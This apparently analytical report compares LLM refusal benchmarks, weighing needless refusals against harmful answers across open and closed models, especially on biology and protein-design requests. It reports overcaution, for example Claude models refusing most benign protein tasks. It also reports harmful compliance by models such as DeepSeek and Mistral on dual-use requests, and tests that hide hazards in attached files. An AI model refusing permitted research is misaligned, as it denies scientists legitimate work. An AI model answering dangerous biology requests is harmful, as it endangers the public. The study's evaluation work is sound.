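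Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without any safety classifiers. Grok's score therefore reflects whatever filters xAI applies, while the scores for DeepSeek and Mistral exclude the filters those companies run or sell. Artificial Analysis chose this method to simulate what a motivated person could do with each model. A company that plans to run Mistral behind a moderation classifier needs a figure that also counts the harmful requests the classifier stops and the harmless ones it blocks by mistake.

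## An audit of 21 open models: does rare refusal mean more harmful answers?

HELM Safety combines false refusals and harmful answers into one XSTest score, so it can't show directly whether models with few false refusals give more harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas measured the two errors separately in 21 open-weight models and found almost no relationship between them, with a correlation of −0.032. A perfect trade-off, with harmful answers rising in a straight line as false refusals fell, would have given −1.

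They used four sets of prompts:

- OR-Bench, with about 80,000 harmless prompts and 655 harmful ones.
- XSTest, with its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts.
- ToxiGen, about 251,000 texts concerning 13 demographic groups, half of them toxic.
- BOLD, 7,201 harmless prompts based on Wikipedia.

The audit produced over 7.1 million responses. Two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, labelled them as refusals, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The main results use the Llama judge's labels. About three quarters of the responses come from ToxiGen, so the audit has far less evidence on harmful requests than its size suggests.

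The table gives the OR-Bench results for eight models, starting with the one that made the fewest false refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas highlight five of them, and the other three (Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B) come from their full results.

| Model | False refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
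| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The full results list 22 models, not 21. The extra one is probably Llama-3.3-70B, the main judge, because the OR-Bench figures for the other 21 give the reported correlation.

Nine of the 22 models refused fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts, and the share of harmful prompts they answered harmfully ranged from 0% to almost 30%. Seven models refused more than 7% of the harmless prompts, and all of them except Airavata, an Indian model, gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of the harmful ones. So models that refused often were usually safe on this test, but safety varied widely among those that rarely refused.

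### What DeepSeek-R1-7B gained by refusing less

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful OR-Bench prompts to DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. At the audit's rates, the expected numbers of errors are:

| Model | False refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 2.6 | 297.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0 | 1.6 |

The DeepSeek model makes about 5 fewer false refusals than Qwen but gives about 296 more harmful answers, or roughly 55 more for each false refusal it avoids. It would make fewer total errors than Qwen if harmless prompts of this kind outnumbered harmful ones by more than 55 to 1. That mix is plausible for a public chatbot, but most developers would consider a harmful answer worse than a needless refusal.

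Among the five highlighted models, DeepSeek-R1-7B is still on the trade-off frontier. None of the other four has a lower false refusal rate, so none can beat it on both measures, however many harmful answers it gives. Qwen-2.5-7B and Falcon are also on the frontier.

DeepSeek-R1-7B is no longer on the frontier once the other models are included, because Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B all had lower rates of both errors. Only Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B remain on the frontier for the full set of OR-Bench results. Mistral remains because it made the fewest false refusals, about 1 in 2,500 harmless prompts. Qwen made about 4 in 2,500 and gave no harmful answers. Mistral therefore made about one fewer false refusal than Qwen per 1,000 harmless prompts, but gave 138 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful prompts.

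### A Qwen model with DeepSeek's name

The only 7B model in the R1 series is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so DeepSeek-R1-7B is a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not a small copy of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained it to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared during the company's work on R1, a process called distillation. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and has 671 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many as the 7B model.

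The distilled model also didn't go through the final round of reinforcement learning, in which DeepSeek rewarded R1 for safe responses. It was built on a maths model that Alibaba's Qwen team (2024) doesn't recommend using for other tasks. The 29.71% is therefore weak evidence about R1 or DeepSeek's later models.

The larger pair gives a cleaner comparison because both models started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek built its 32B model from it, and Alibaba trained its own instruction-following version. DeepSeek's false refusal rate was lower by less than one per 1,000 harmless prompts, but its model gave 157 more harmful answers per 1,000 harmful prompts. The difference must come from what each company did to the base model. Alibaba's version shows that a model built on this base could answer nearly every harmless prompt without giving harmful answers.

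Distillation can also undo safety training that a model already has. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.3 70B with DeepSeek's distilled version of it, and also tested R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The first three columns give the share of responses to harmful requests that were safe.

| Model | AIR-Bench | Cyberattacks | Misuse of a code interpreter | XSTest safe prompts fully answered |
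|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% | 96.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% | 96.0% |
| o3-mini | 70.1% | 80.9% | 95.4% | 92.8% |

The distilled Llama did worse than the original Llama in every column, so its weaker safeguards didn't reduce false refusals. It gave more safe responses than R1 to cyberattack requests but fewer on AIR-Bench, so a distilled model is a poor substitute for R1 in a safety test.

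In Chinese, the effect was less consistent. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, found that the distilled 7B model gave harmful responses to 3.0% of risky questions, compared with 7.1% for Alibaba's instruction-following maths model. The distilled model also refused slightly fewer (60.5% against 64.2%). But DeepSeek had started from a different model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. Of the six distilled models, four had lower harm rates than their comparison models and two had higher rates.

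Tests of R1 itself suggest a pattern similar to the audit's. *FalseReject* (2025) found that R1 complied fully with 87.5% of harmless prompts that look harmful, and gave a safe full or partial answer to 99.7%. DeepSeek's own tests found that unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of risky questions. These results are better grounds for calling R1 a low-refusal model with weak safeguards than the audit's results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

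### Weak evidence that families keep their habits

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that refusal behaviour varies less within a model family than between families. They infer that training after the initial text-prediction stage affects safety more than a model's architecture or size does. If they are right, a company could get a fair idea of a new model's refusal behaviour from an older model in the same family.

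The audit's statistical test covers only two families, with three models of about the same size in each. Qwen's false refusal rates on ToxiGen were indeed stable, at 3.2%, 2.7% and 3.3% for generations 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Llama's were 6.6% for Llama 2, 17.1% for Llama 3 and 8.6% for Llama 3.1. The audit's text mentions the rise from 6.6% to 8.6% but leaves out the 17.1% in between.

An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the differences within them, gave p = 0.07 for false refusals and p = 0.14 for harmful compliance. Neither result meets the usual 0.05 threshold. Harmful compliance was below 0.12% for all six models, so there was hardly any variation to explain. Harmful compliance varied more on OR-Bench, where Qwen's rate fell from 4.30% in version 1.5 to 0.16% in version 2.5.

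Other tests show large differences within model families. Cui and colleagues found that the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of their hard harmless prompts and accepted 5.3% of the toxic ones. By January 2024 the model had become much more permissive, refusing 12.7% of the harmless prompts and accepting 37.9% of the toxic ones. Size can matter too. *FalseReject* reports that the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 complied with 78% of harmless prompts, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 complied with only 56%.

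The claim about training is more convincing than the claim about families because the 32B comparison supports it directly. But it's difficult to say which part of a company's training causes a difference, because companies don't disclose the data and methods behind their instruction-following versions. Kim and Kim ran their main experiments on base models for this reason.

### How far the results depend on the judge and the test

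The audit's two judges agreed much less about harmful compliance than about false refusals. For example, on ToxiGen the Llama judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful compliance rate of 0.11%, while the Qwen judge gave it 1.12%. The false refusal rates they gave the same model were 8.61% and 8.71%.

A tenfold disagreement matters a lot when comparing models with rates below 1%, but it couldn't easily account for the gap between 0.16% and 29.71%. A Qwen judge's bias toward Qwen models can't explain that gap either, because the figures come from the Llama judge. That judge may still have overstated the harmfulness of DeepSeek's models if it read their reasoning as well as their final answers. Zhou and colleagues found that R1's reasoning was usually less safe than the answer that followed, and Al Hasan and Biswas don't mention removing the reasoning.

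To decide which judge was more reliable, one of the researchers read 50 XSTest responses on which the judges had disagreed. He agreed with the Llama judge in 47 cases and with the Qwen judge in 41. Those counts add up to 88, but if the judges gave different labels each time, the total could be at most 50, because he could agree with only one of them on each response. The audit's appendix also reports that the judges agreed perfectly on XSTest. The check therefore gives no good reason to trust one judge over the other.

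The reported XSTest rates are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided both kinds of error by all 450 prompts instead of by the 250 safe or 200 unsafe ones. If so, DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to 56 of the 200 unsafe prompts. Its rate would be 28% instead of 12.44%, close to its OR-Bench rate. Mistral-7B's would rise from 2.00% to 4.5%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's would stay at zero.

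The same trade-off looks very different on ToxiGen, where DeepSeek-R1-7B had a false refusal rate of 0.93% and a harmful compliance rate of 0.22%, compared with 3.32% and 0.01% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Per 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, the DeepSeek model made about 24 fewer false refusals and gave only about 2 more harmful answers. On these figures, a company could reasonably prefer the DeepSeek model if it mainly worried about hateful text, but not if it worried about requests like those in OR-Bench.

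### The conflict with OR-Bench

Cui and colleagues had found a strong trade-off with OR-Bench, the same test that produced the audit's near-zero correlation. They reported a correlation of 0.89 between refusals of harmless prompts and refusals of toxic ones. The audit counts toxic prompts accepted rather than refused, and on that measure their correlation becomes −0.89.

Part of the conflict is statistical. The audit reports a linear correlation of −0.032, but a single extreme model can change a linear correlation considerably. Airavata refused almost four times as many harmless prompts as any other model, and without it the correlation is about −0.40. A rank correlation, which Cui and colleagues used, is less sensitive to extreme values and comes to about −0.31 for all 21 models. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around −0.032 runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, and a moderate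 trade-off is still possible.

None of these figures is close to −0.89, so the choice of statistic explains only part of the difference. The choice of harmless prompts doesn't explain the rest. Cui and colleagues based their correlation on about 1,000 hard prompts, but they also published results on all 80,000 prompts for 20 of the models they tested. The rank correlation in those results is about −0.88.

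The studies also measured harmful behaviour differently. Cui and colleagues counted any direct answer to a toxic prompt as acceptance, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted only answers with unsafe content. Five models appear in both studies:

| Model | Toxic prompts accepted (Cui and colleagues) | Harmful compliance (Al Hasan and Biswas) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4% | 0.00% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.0% | 0.00% |
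| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 0.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0% | 0.46% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 15.0% | 4.30% |

The audit's rates are far lower, presumably because many of the answers were safe. But the models rank in the same order, apart from a tie at zero, so the change of measure can't have weakened a rank correlation much, at least for these five.

The choice of models is therefore the most likely main cause. Cui and colleagues tested models mostly from large developers, and many differed mainly in how readily they refused, which produces a strong negative correlation. Al Hasan and Biswas included newer Qwen models that rarely made either error, and smaller regional models such as Airavata that often made both. Such differences in how well models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones make the correlation more positive.

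On ToxiGen, the trade-off reversed. Models with more false refusals also tended to give more harmful answers, with a correlation of about 0.72 across the 21 models. Airavata had the highest rate of both errors, refusing half of the harmless prompts and giving harmful answers to 4.2% of the toxic ones.

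## A test on biology research questions

OR-Bench's harmless and harmful prompts differ in subject and wording as well as in risk, so a model can tell them apart by subject or wording rather than by risk. RefusalBench, released in May 2026, keeps the task the same and changes only the biological target. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence built it to find out which models scientists can rely on for protein design.

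The benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set asks for one kind of work, such as predicting a protein's structure or designing an enzyme, at three levels of risk:

- Benign prompts concern human proteins that are possible drug targets and have no biosecurity flags.
- Borderline prompts concern proteins from organisms that require a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens.
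- Dual-use prompts concern toxins, organisms that require the highest containment level, or select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly.

In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. Scientists may have good reasons to ask for any of these. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might neutralise it.

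A separate group of 15 prompts is explicitly aimed at harm. Each prompt asks for usable procedures and mentions no medical or defensive purpose. Weidener and colleagues expect a well-designed model to refuse at least 95% of them, and they keep the prompts' wording private.

They sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, using a system prompt to tell the model to act as a helpful research assistant and answer as completely as possible. Each model therefore gave about 235 responses at each level of risk, plus 75 to the prompts that models should refuse.

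### Two versions of Youden's J

The table shows how often ten of the models refused. It gives Youden's J twice, because the result depends on which prompts count as harmful.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Should-refuse | J (dual-use) | J (should-refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
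| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 9.3% | 0.013 | 0.093 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.009 |
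| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 14.7% | −0.004 | 0.142 |

For Grok 4.20, the calculations are:

J (dual-use) = 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787

J (should-refuse) = 1.000 − 0.030 = 0.970

Weidener and colleagues report 0.787 in the paper's abstract and 0.97 on the project's website. On the website, they call the should-refuse version the paper's headline metric, but in the paper they treat the dual-use version as the main one.

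The choice matters most for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It refused nearly all the openly dangerous requests but only 17% of the dual-use ones, so its J is either among the best in the test or close to zero. The should-refuse version measures harmful compliance more closely, because answering a dual-use prompt may help someone develop a treatment. But it uses only 15 prompts, which a model might recognise from their wording alone.

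Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 did badly on both versions. Mistral refused one of its 235 benign requests and two of its 235 dual-use requests, so its J is 2/235 − 1/235, or 0.004. DeepSeek refused no benign requests and three dual-use requests. Each model refused only one of the 75 should-refuse requests. Both made almost no false refusals, but whether they refused a request depended very little on whether it was dangerous.

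DeepSeek R1's negative J comes from a single refused benign request, so it isn't evidence that R1 is more likely to answer dangerous requests than benign ones. Still, R1 refused only 11 of the 75 requests it should have refused.

### Reputation was a poor guide

Grok 4.20 has the highest J on both versions. xAI had marketed the Grok family as rebellious, but by this release it had trained its refusal policy into the model. Grok refused every dangerous request, as did all four Claude models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, but it refused far fewer benign requests than they did.

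Grok's lead on the dual-use version is less secure. Per 100 prompts at each level, it made about 29 fewer false refusals than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but failed to refuse about 18 more dual-use requests. If both kinds of request were equally common, Sonnet would be the better choice for anyone who considers a dual-use answer more than 1.6 times as bad as a false refusal.

The effective sample size at each level is also closer to the 47 prompts than to the 235 responses, because a model tends to treat the same prompt the same way each time. With 47 prompts, the difference of 0.11 between the two models has a margin of error of roughly 0.18, so Grok's lead could be due to chance. The gap of 0.29 on the should-refuse version is too large to be due to chance.

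Amazon never marketed Nova Pro as permissive, but the model refused about 1% of dual-use requests, 9% of the requests that every model should refuse, and none of the benign or borderline ones. A company that chose Nova Pro over Grok because of Grok's reputation would have got a much less cautious model.

A developer's country didn't predict refusal either. Among the Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of all requests in the main test, while DeepSeek V3.2 refused 0.6%. The US models ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 91% for Claude Opus 4.7. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between US and Asian models in how often they refused benign prompts (p = 0.39). However, they compared only ten models with six, which is too few to detect a moderate difference. Mistral was the only European developer.

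The company that made the model mattered much more. For the same kind of task at the same level of risk, a Claude model's odds of refusing were about 21 times those of other developers' models. Allowing for the small number of models, the plausible range is about 6 to 78 times.

### Filters, labels and hedged answers

Many of Claude's refusals probably came from a filter. The judge models attributed 2,218 of its 2,223 refusals in the main test to safety policy. VibeCodingScientist (2026) explains in *Add Claude Opus 4.8 (post-v1.1, rotated v1.3 council)*, a note on the project's code page, that Anthropic's service rejects such requests without returning any text. According to the same note, Amazon's cloud service is stricter and blocks Claude from answering any protein-engineering prompts, even those about harmless human targets, so the project reached Claude by another route.

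Weidener and colleagues also tested five of the models on 36 of the prompts under four other system prompt conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 94% to 100% of requests under each condition and never answered a borderline or dual-use request. This is consistent with a filter that blocks requests regardless of the system prompt.

The other models were much easier to influence. One system prompt told them to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop or acquire harmful biological agents. Mistral Large 3 then refused 36% of requests, DeepSeek R1 refused 31% and Nova Pro refused 87%, compared with less than 1% for each under the original prompt. A business that deploys one of these models can make it more cautious by adding a few sentences to the system prompt.

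But the extra caution can be indiscriminate. Only two thirds of the 36 prompts were borderline or dual-use, so Nova Pro's 87% refusal rate means it refused at least 60% of the benign ones, even if it refused all the others. The published figures don't show how Mistral's or DeepSeek's new refusals were split between the levels.

The wording of the prompts may have made the test easier than real screening. In the one set the paper prints in full, the dual-use prompt labels its target as a select agent. A model or filter that reacted only to this label would get credit for recognising the risk. If many prompts contain similar labels, J partly measures how well a model detects them.

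J also counts a partial answer the same as a full one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64% of dual-use requests, adding caveats or leaving out substantive parts, and full answers to 16%. DeepSeek R1 gave partial answers to 36% and full answers to 59%. Mistral Large 3 gave full answers to 81%. Nine of the 18 leading models in the test refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but gave partial answers to at least a tenth of them.

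Some of these partial answers may contain a usable procedure with a disclaimer, and others little beyond textbook material. Weidener and colleagues didn't distinguish between the two, so Gemini's low refusal rate could overstate how much dangerous help it gave.

### A larger test with different results

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues at SecureBio, a US biosecurity organisation, tested 52 models on a wider range of biology in *BioTIER* (2026). Fifteen experts wrote 398 risky prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Many of the harmless prompts deliberately touch on sensitive subjects such as virology and biosafety. Each model received every prompt ten times.

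For some models the paper gives only a range for harmless prompts, so the table gives a range for J as well.

| Model | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% | 0.81–0.84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% | 0.76–0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% | 0.73 |
| Mistral (three models) | 9–10% | 98–100% | 0.07–0.10 |
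| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% | 0.04–0.06 |

BioTIER confirms that Mistral's and DeepSeek's models hardly distinguish risky biology questions from harmless ones. It also confirms that Grok 4.20 made few false refusals and refused most risky requests. But Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly better at telling risky questions from harmless ones, so BioTIER doesn't confirm that Grok was the best at this.

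When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on July 2, Grok 4.20 refused only 68% of the risky prompts, and its J fell to between 0.61 and 0.68. GPT-5.5's refusals of risky prompts fell from 67% to 52%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed the same. The prompts and grading hadn't changed, so the companies had probably altered their models or filters, and such changes can make a closed model's benchmark score out of date within weeks.

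The two benchmarks' results conflict most sharply for Kimi K2.6, which refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's risky prompts but 92% of RefusalBench's benign ones. Neither paper establishes why, but protein-design tasks might trigger refusals that other biology questions don't, or Weidener and colleagues might have accessed Kimi through a service with an extra filter.

The conflict also weakens the finding about countries. Among RefusalBench's original 19 models, Kimi was the only Asian model to refuse more than 6% of the benign prompts, whereas five US models refused more than 30%. MiniMax M3, an Asian model that Weidener and colleagues added later, refused 21%. Every Chinese model refused fewer than half of BioTIER's risky prompts. Most of those models have open weights, though, so the lack of a provider's filter may explain their low refusal rates better than nationality does.

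Some developers now report both how often their own models refuse BioTIER's risky prompts and how often they answer its harmless ones. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 64.6% of the risky prompts, the second-highest rate among 13 models, and answered only slightly fewer harmless ones than the other models did.

### When the danger is in the data

RefusalBench and BioTIER put the request in the prompt, but scientists using AI agents often attach files. In LatchBio's benchmark, the hazard is hidden in attached files. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) reports the benchmark's first run, on 16 combinations of model and agent software, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok 4.20. Grok 4.6 later did well on it.

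Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards, so its J was negative. Across the 16 combinations, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. The two rates were strongly correlated (0.91). Wintermute and colleagues think the safeguards were mostly reacting to words such as "pathogen", which were common in the routine tasks but avoided in the hazardous ones.

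Filters caused most of the refusals. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4%. Filters offered separately from a model can also misjudge routine research. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* found that Mistral's newer classifier, Shieldstral, rated routine research as more dangerous on average than the hidden threats.

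Grok 4.6 seems to work differently. LatchBio reports that the model itself, not a filter, made nearly all of the refusals. For instance, it detected when a virus file had a false label or a harmless cover story didn't match the attached data. An earlier version of Grok 4.6 had done significantly worse on the same test. The improvement suggests that a model can give fewer false refusals and fewer harmful answers if it examines the biology instead of the vocabulary, though Grok 4.6 still missed many of the hidden hazards.

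### What a 77% refusal rate costs

Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of requests about human proteins with no biosecurity flags. A researcher who asks a single question can try another model, but in automated work, where an AI agent predicts a structure, designs a sequence and then checks the result, one refusal can stop the whole process.

If a project needs answers to three benign prompts and each refusal is independent, Opus 4.7 would answer all three about 1% of the time (0.234³), compared with 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91% for Grok 4.20. In practice, the chance of refusal depends heavily on the task. Together, the four Claude models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a structure, 84% of those to design an enzyme and all of those to make a protein more stable.

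In the experiment with other system prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more benign requests when the prompt stated that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work. It refused 62% of them, up from 42% with the original prompt.

Researchers notice the refusals. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, which worked on the benchmark, described his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". Refusals can also cancel out a model's advantage in ability. In another LatchBio test, on working out what biological sequences and structures do, Claude Opus 5 had the highest endpoint pass rate, at 50.3%, but Grok 4.6 led with 44.1% when refusals counted as failures.

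Anthropic is strict because its best models might help people with only basic technical training produce known biological weapons. According to Marshall and colleagues, evidence of this risk led the company to give Claude Opus 4.8 protections equivalent to its AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic concluded that the model didn't reach its next threshold, which concerns helping experts develop new weapons. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41% of BioTIER's risky prompts, which is consistent with a policy aimed at the most capable models.

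A biological attack could kill enough people to justify refusing nearly all of BioTIER's risky prompts. That risk is a weaker reason to refuse to help stabilise a harmless human protein, unless such refusals also stop dangerous requests that a narrower filter would miss.

On RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 refused every dual-use and should-refuse request, but also 33% of the benign ones. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them were benign. On these direct requests, Opus 4.7's stricter safeguards mostly produced more false refusals. They might resist jailbreaks better, which the benchmark doesn't test.

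Anthropic seems to have partly reversed the change. Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the benign prompts and still refused every dual-use one, which raised its J from 0.23 to 0.43. Weidener and colleagues had to replace two of the three judge models, which had become unavailable, so comparisons with older models are less exact. This should matter little for Claude, because most of its refusals are blocks that can be identified without a judge.

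The harmless BioTIER prompts that Claude refused were mostly close to the line between safe and dangerous biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* therefore argues that drawing this line more clearly could reduce false refusals without making models less safe. Marshall and colleagues also recommend giving verified scientists access to dual-use material while refusing the most dangerous requests from almost everyone. Such a system would need its own safeguards, because checking a scientist's employer is easier than checking their intentions, and people can share passwords.

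Google has shown that a stricter filter doesn't have to block much harmless work. Between May and July 2026, it began blocking risky biology requests before Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer them. The share of BioTIER's risky prompts that went unanswered rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts that Gemini answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.
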